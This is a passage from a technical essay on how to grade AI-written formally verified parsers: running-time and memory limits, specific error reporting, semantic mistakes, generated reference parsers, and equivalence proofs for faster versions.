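The theorems don't cover running time. A sensor parser could try every valid reading until one matches the input, which would satisfy every theorem but never finish in practice. Less extreme cases have occurred in Djinnlang. GPT 6 Astra's first compressor was provably correct but ran out of stack space and crashed on all three test files, and its first Sudoku solver didn't finish within 15 minutes. After optimization, the compressor needed 25.6 seconds for 4 MB of text, while Claude's needed 0.63 seconds. Henniger and colleagues want to add bounds on running time to the language. Until then, a grader has to measure running time itself. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* also recommends checking correctness and performance separately. It gives the example of an AI-written change to hundreds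 of files, where types guaranteed correctness and people benchmarked the generated C code.

Memory also needs a limit, as the crash of lean-zip's archive parser showed. Such limits can conflict with the format. asn1c refuses lists of more than 200 elements because a tiny message could otherwise declare an enormous list of empty items. Zhou and colleagues count this as an inconsistency, since the standard allows longer lists, but a server's operator may well prefer the limit. The definition of a valid value should include the permitted limits, so that the grader doesn't penalize a parser for a sensible precaution.

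The sensor theorems represent every error as `none`. A person repairing a message wants to know whether the kind was unknown or the length was wrong. The grader can require this by replacing `none` with a list of specific errors and defining when each applies, but that takes work. Henniger and colleagues wrote Djinnlang's own compiler in Djinnlang, and error messages make up a fair amount of its 4,088-line specification.

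Finally, a correct parser can return a value that makes no sense or that the program handles badly. The sensor format treats the payload as plain bytes, so none of the theorems above rules out a program that reads the two bytes of a temperature in the wrong order. If the maker adds the temperature to the description, F can cover this mistake. Other rules belong to the application. OpenAirInterface parsed its input correctly but crashed when an optional field was absent, because the program assumed that the field was always there.

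### Generating the parser instead

The test grader needs a verified parser for the format before it can grade other parsers. EverParse and Vest can generate one from a description of some formats, and VUPER's compiler can generate one from the ASN.1 definitions it supports. If one of these tools can handle the format, the simplest solution is often to use the generated parser instead of asking an AI system to write one, which leaves only the task of making sure the description is correct.

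There are still reasons to want another parser. The generator may not support the format, or may produce code in the wrong language. An existing program may need the parsed values in its own data structures. The generated parser may also be too slow. VUPER, which Zhou and colleagues intend as a reference for testing, takes about four times as long as the C libraries. Finally, somebody may want to measure how well an AI system writes parsers.

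If speed is the only problem, the generated parser can serve as the specification. The candidate writes a faster function and proves one theorem:

```
theorem same (b : List UInt8) : fast_parse b = parse b
```

If `fast_parse` is proved to return the same result as `parse` on every input, everything already proved about `parse` also holds for `fast_parse`. Claude used this method for the fast version of lean-zip, and Henniger and colleagues similarly ask a model to speed up a program while keeping its proof obligations the same. If the candidate fails to find a proof, users can keep running the slower parser.
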